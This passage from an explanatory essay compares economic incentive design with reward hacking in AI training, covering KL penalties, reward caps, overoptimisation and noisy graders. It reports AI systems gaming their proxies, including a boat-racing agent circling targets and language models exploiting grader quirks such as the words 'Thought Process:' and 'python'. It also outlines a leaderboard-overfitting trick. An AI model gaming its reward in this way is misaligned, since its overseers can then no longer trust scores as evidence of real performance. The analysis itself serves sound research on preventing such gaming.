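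Evidence from schools in Chicago and New York gives some indirect support for weaker incentives. In Chicago, cheating was about 20% more likely in a class for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its pupils whose scores counted in official results. In New York's high school exams, bunching at a score of 55 shrank as that score came to matter less for graduation. Both patterns suggest that people game less when they have less to gain, but neither shows whether teaching got better or worse.

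Weaker incentives may reduce useful effort along with gaming. A hospital that receives its death rates in private has less at stake than one whose rates the public can see. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) concludes from two studies that report cards affect patient selection and improve quality only when the public sees them. If that is right, keeping report cards private would prevent both the patient selection and the improvement in quality. But one of the two studies, by Dranove and colleagues, compared states that published detailed report cards with states that did not, and didn't test what happens when hospitals receive the same information in private.

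There is even less evidence on making rewards less predictable. The Kenyan phone experiment compared hidden and disclosed formulas, but its participants had no other duties to neglect, so it couldn't show whether hiding the formula leads people to balance their effort across duties.

Bevan and Hood's 2004 proposal for more randomness in assessing English hospitals was likewise an argument rather than a trial. Their 2006 article supports it by suggesting that gaming got worse because the targets were so transparent. On this account, honest managers could see that gaming was rewarded and that honesty put them at a disadvantage, so some of them started gaming too.

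Measuring performance at random, unannounced times would discourage some of the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe, but not all of it. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times. If they had not known which weeks would count, they would have had to keep up the effort all year or risk a bad result. But an ambulance trust that rewrote its response times could have altered the records for every week, so preventing this would have required an independent check of the records.

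## Does the same reasoning apply to AI systems trained on a proxy?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. When a system learns to raise the score without achieving that goal, researchers call it reward hacking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to spin around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

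Language models can also game the measures used to train them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic graders used in this training. In one study, the grader was another language model, which tended to approve answers that opened with a promise of careful reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

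### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract, because neither an employer nor a reward designer can foresee every situation or measure everything they care about. They therefore apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to machines. For example, a self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for making room for other drivers, so a deliberately weak reward for speed may be better than a strong one.

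Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss differences between employees and AI systems. An employee has goals of his own, whereas the designer chooses the system's goal. The system also needs no wage, so the designer pays no risk premium and doesn't have to compensate anyone for the effort of faking. Both costs helped to justify weak incentives in the earlier models. Apart from the computing bill, reward hacking is a problem for the designer only if it does harm or displaces useful work.

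AI systems also differ from people in a way that counts against weak rewards. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. He walks around it, although his contract doesn't mention vases, because he expects blame or a deduction if he breaks it. A robot with the same reward has no such reason to avoid the vase. A fixed wage works for people who already want to do a reasonable job, and a designer can't assume that of a machine.

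Wang and Huang (2026) model the comparison in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the designer can score. The score drives a share s of the system's behaviour, and the designer's true goals, as far as the system has absorbed them, drive the rest. If the designer values a quality at w and the score gives it weight r, the system acts as if that quality's weight were sr + (1 − s)w. For an unscored quality, r = 0, so the weight is only (1 − s)w.

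Suppose there are two qualities, each with w = 1, and the score covers only the first, with r = 1. If output is the square root of effort, the system allocates effort in proportion to the square of each weight. At s = 0.8 the weights are 1 and 0.2, so the unscored quality gets about 4% of the effort. At s = 0.4 it gets 26%. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the total value from 83% to 97% of the maximum.

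Relying less on the score doesn't reduce total effort here because the effort budget is fixed. An employee whose bonus shrinks may work less, but this system only moves its effort elsewhere. Taken literally, the example implies that the designer should reduce s to zero, since the true goals would then direct all of the system's effort. In practice, any behavior the score doesn't shape comes from the system's earlier training, which may have taught it bad habits or not taught it the task at all.

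Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 40 tools create 820. A designer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools but only 24% with 40. The argument is theoretical, with no experiments, and it counts every interaction equally, although many may hardly matter.

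### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A designer can't always weaken a reward by making it smaller. A system that only maximises its score will make the same choices if she divides every score by ten. One common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so halving every score has no effect. A smaller bonus weakens an employee's incentive because his dislike of effort stays the same. To weaken a system's incentive in the same way, the designer needs to include something else in its objective that stays the same size when the scores shrink.

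The usual choice is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If p₀(y) is the reference model's probability of producing output y, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

p(y) proportional to p₀(y) · exp(score/τ).

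Here 1/τ corresponds to the bonus rate β. Suppose a model produces three kinds of output. Good outputs start with a share of 0.30, score 2 on the proxy and have a true value of 1. Ordinary outputs start at 0.69, score 0 and have a true value of 0. Outputs that exploit the proxy start at 0.01, score 6 and have a true value of −1.

| Penalty τ | Good | Ordinary | Exploiting | Average score | True value |
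|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 43% | 51% | 5% | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 48% | 40% | 12% | 1.66 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 58% | 4.13 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 5.96 | −0.98 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while the true value peaks when τ is about 2.7. The case for low power is stronger here than in the earlier model of faking, where gaming was the same multiple of honest work at every bonus rate. Here the ratio rises from about one exploiting output for every eight good ones at τ = 3 to almost two for every good one at τ = 1.

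Mild training helps in this example because the reference model rarely produces an exploiting output. If 10% of its outputs were exploiting and 60% were ordinary, its true value would be 0.20 before training, and any training on this score would lower that value.

Capping the score can work better than weakening it. If no output can score more than 2, an exploiting output scores no higher than a good one and stays rare. With this cap, the true value at τ = 1 is 0.72 rather than −0.26. But the designer has to know roughly the highest score an output can get without exploiting the measure. If she instead gave 2 to every output that scored at least 3, and 0 to the rest, she would reward only the exploits, and the true value would fall to 0.21.

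Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that capping the reward limits how far a model can move from the reference model. They also prove that the best capped reward in their setting has only two levels, with the maximum reward for every response above a threshold and nothing for those below it. The purpose of this coarse reward is to overcome the reference model's habits rather than to prevent gaming.

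In their example, the reference model gives politically slanted answers 90% of the time and neutral ones 10% of the time. A user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and τ = 1, the trained model still gives slanted answers 77% of the time. With exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3, the share falls to 31%. A weak incentive therefore preserves much of what is wrong with the reference model. The theorem also assumes that the reward's designer knows what the user values, so it does not cover cases where worthless outputs can pass a threshold.

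### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

The rise and fall in the table matches an early experimental result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the language models' answers rose and then fell, which the paper calls overoptimisation.

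They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not a bonus rate). The true score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better true scores.

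Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the penalty brought no measurable gain in true score. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. If the finding holds more generally, a designer could do equally well without the penalty by training for less time.

Some later methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern with these methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. Correcting for length, one of the easiest features to exploit, didn't eliminate the problem and may have made it worse.

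*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the quality of the proxy, using proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Its theory implies that the divergence a designer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable improvement with the square root of that logarithm. The measured peaks fitted this prediction closely. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to the safe divergence, whether the designer starts with a thousand comparisons or a million. As in the one-task model, a better measure justifies a stronger incentive, but here only a slightly stronger one. The "true" score came from a model with 70 billion parameters, so the results might differ with human judgement.

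A designer can also limit the system's capability rather than its reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal defined by outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe because it takes skill to do great damage. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Like the best τ in the table, the right amount depends on facts about the proxy's errors that the designer may not know.

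### Noise and switched graders

The dean's random draw in the earlier example worked only because her lecturers disliked risk. A system trained to maximise expected reward is risk-neutral, so the same argument should fail for it. Adding fresh random error with a mean of zero to each score leaves the average score of every output unchanged, so the same behaviour is still best.

The same reasoning applies to a designer who switches between graders at random. If a coin toss decides whether a grader checks accuracy or clarity, the system behaves as if the designer had openly averaged the two scores. When a unit of effort raises the accuracy score slightly more than it would raise the clarity score, the system puts all its effort into accuracy. To get both qualities, the designer could reward the lower of the two scores. This argument is a derivation rather than an experimental result, and it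 is only approximate for methods such as GRPO, which rescale the scores within each group.

Switching between graders can still reduce the reward from an exploit. If a trick scores 6 with one of three graders and 0 with the others, its average score is only 2, the same as a good output in the earlier example. Averaging all three graders' scores would do the same, but it takes more work because every grader has to score every output. Neither approach helps much if one trick fools all the graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes.

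There is more direct evidence on random errors. Many graders only mark an answer right or wrong, so their errors can't average out to zero for each answer: a correct answer can only lose marks and a wrong one can only gain them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) shows that, if errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the average reward is a straight-line function of the correct one. Its slope is

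J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

Random errors therefore shrink the difference between right and wrong answers without reversing it, as long as J is positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) conclude from a mathematical model that such errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. When they trained a model to write Python programs, accuracy improved with J above zero and got worse with J below zero. In practice, though, training time is limited, and Gupta and Joshi report that with J = 0.3 the model ended at about 15% or 16% accuracy, depending on the kind of error, compared with 21% when the grader made none.

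With a KL penalty, random errors also change the final result. They multiply every difference in reward by J, which has the same effect as replacing τ with τ/J. With a grader whose J is 0.6, a τ of 1.8 therefore acts like a τ of 3. This may be why Gupta and Joshi find that random errors lower final accuracy when training includes such a penalty. Noise does weaken the incentive here, but a designer who wants that can raise τ directly and keep the accurate grader, just as an employer can cut a bonus rate without making the performance measure less accurate.

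Models vary widely in how much noise they tolerate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that training is robust to errors, because the encouraging results come from randomly reversed rewards, while most real graders follow fixed rules and repeat the same mistakes.

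A system can learn to exploit a consistent grading mistake. In controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it. The reason was the trick's low average reward, not its risk. A trick that earns 1 point half the time earns 0.5 on average, so a guaranteed half point should have been equally unattractive. Random checks on suspicious answers could therefore deter an exploit if they catch it often enough that honest answers earn more on average.

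Noise also has a different effect when a designer selects the highest-scoring of many outputs. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed error. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value then rises by only a fraction of any increase in the score, v/(v + σ²), which is the same fraction employers apply when judging talent in the career-concerns model. The selected output's true value will fall short of its score on average, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value. True scores fell in their experiments, so the proxies must also have had other kinds of error.

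### Limited feedback and hidden tests

Benchmarks and competitions also use coarse feedback to limit how much participants can learn about the hidden test answers. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, participants can submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and participants can use that information to improve their results on that test without building a better model.

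Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 400 sets of random guesses. She reverses all the answers in every set that scores below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 400 sets. Her combined answers will score about 60% on this test, although she would still do no better than chance on new questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals less. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. The scores of the 400 random sets typically differ from 50% by less than one percentage point, so with a margin of three points, nearly all of them would get the same reply and she couldn't tell which to reverse.

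Under the usual system, the leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the same increase raises the guaranteed limit on the error by only about 26%. In a real Kaggle competition with little overfitting, Blum and Hardt found no statistically significant difference between the Ladder's rankings and Kaggle's, so the coarser feedback did not noticeably worsen the rankings.

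The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts, a problem related to cloned entries in model rankings. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Kaggle also keeps part of the test for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking after the competition closes. The Ladder and the private test limit what participants can learn about the test without making winning less valuable, so they work differently from a smaller bonus or a KL penalty. They also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If graders favour long answers, a model that writes long answers will do well on hidden questions too.

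Hiding the scoring rule does little to prevent gaming during training, because a system that receives thousands of scores can adapt to a fixed rule without seeing it. A hidden test is more useful for checking the trained system. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, programming tests that accepted some faulty programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. But if developers repeatedly use the same hidden test to choose between versions of a model, information about the test leaks into their choices, as it does through a leaderboard.
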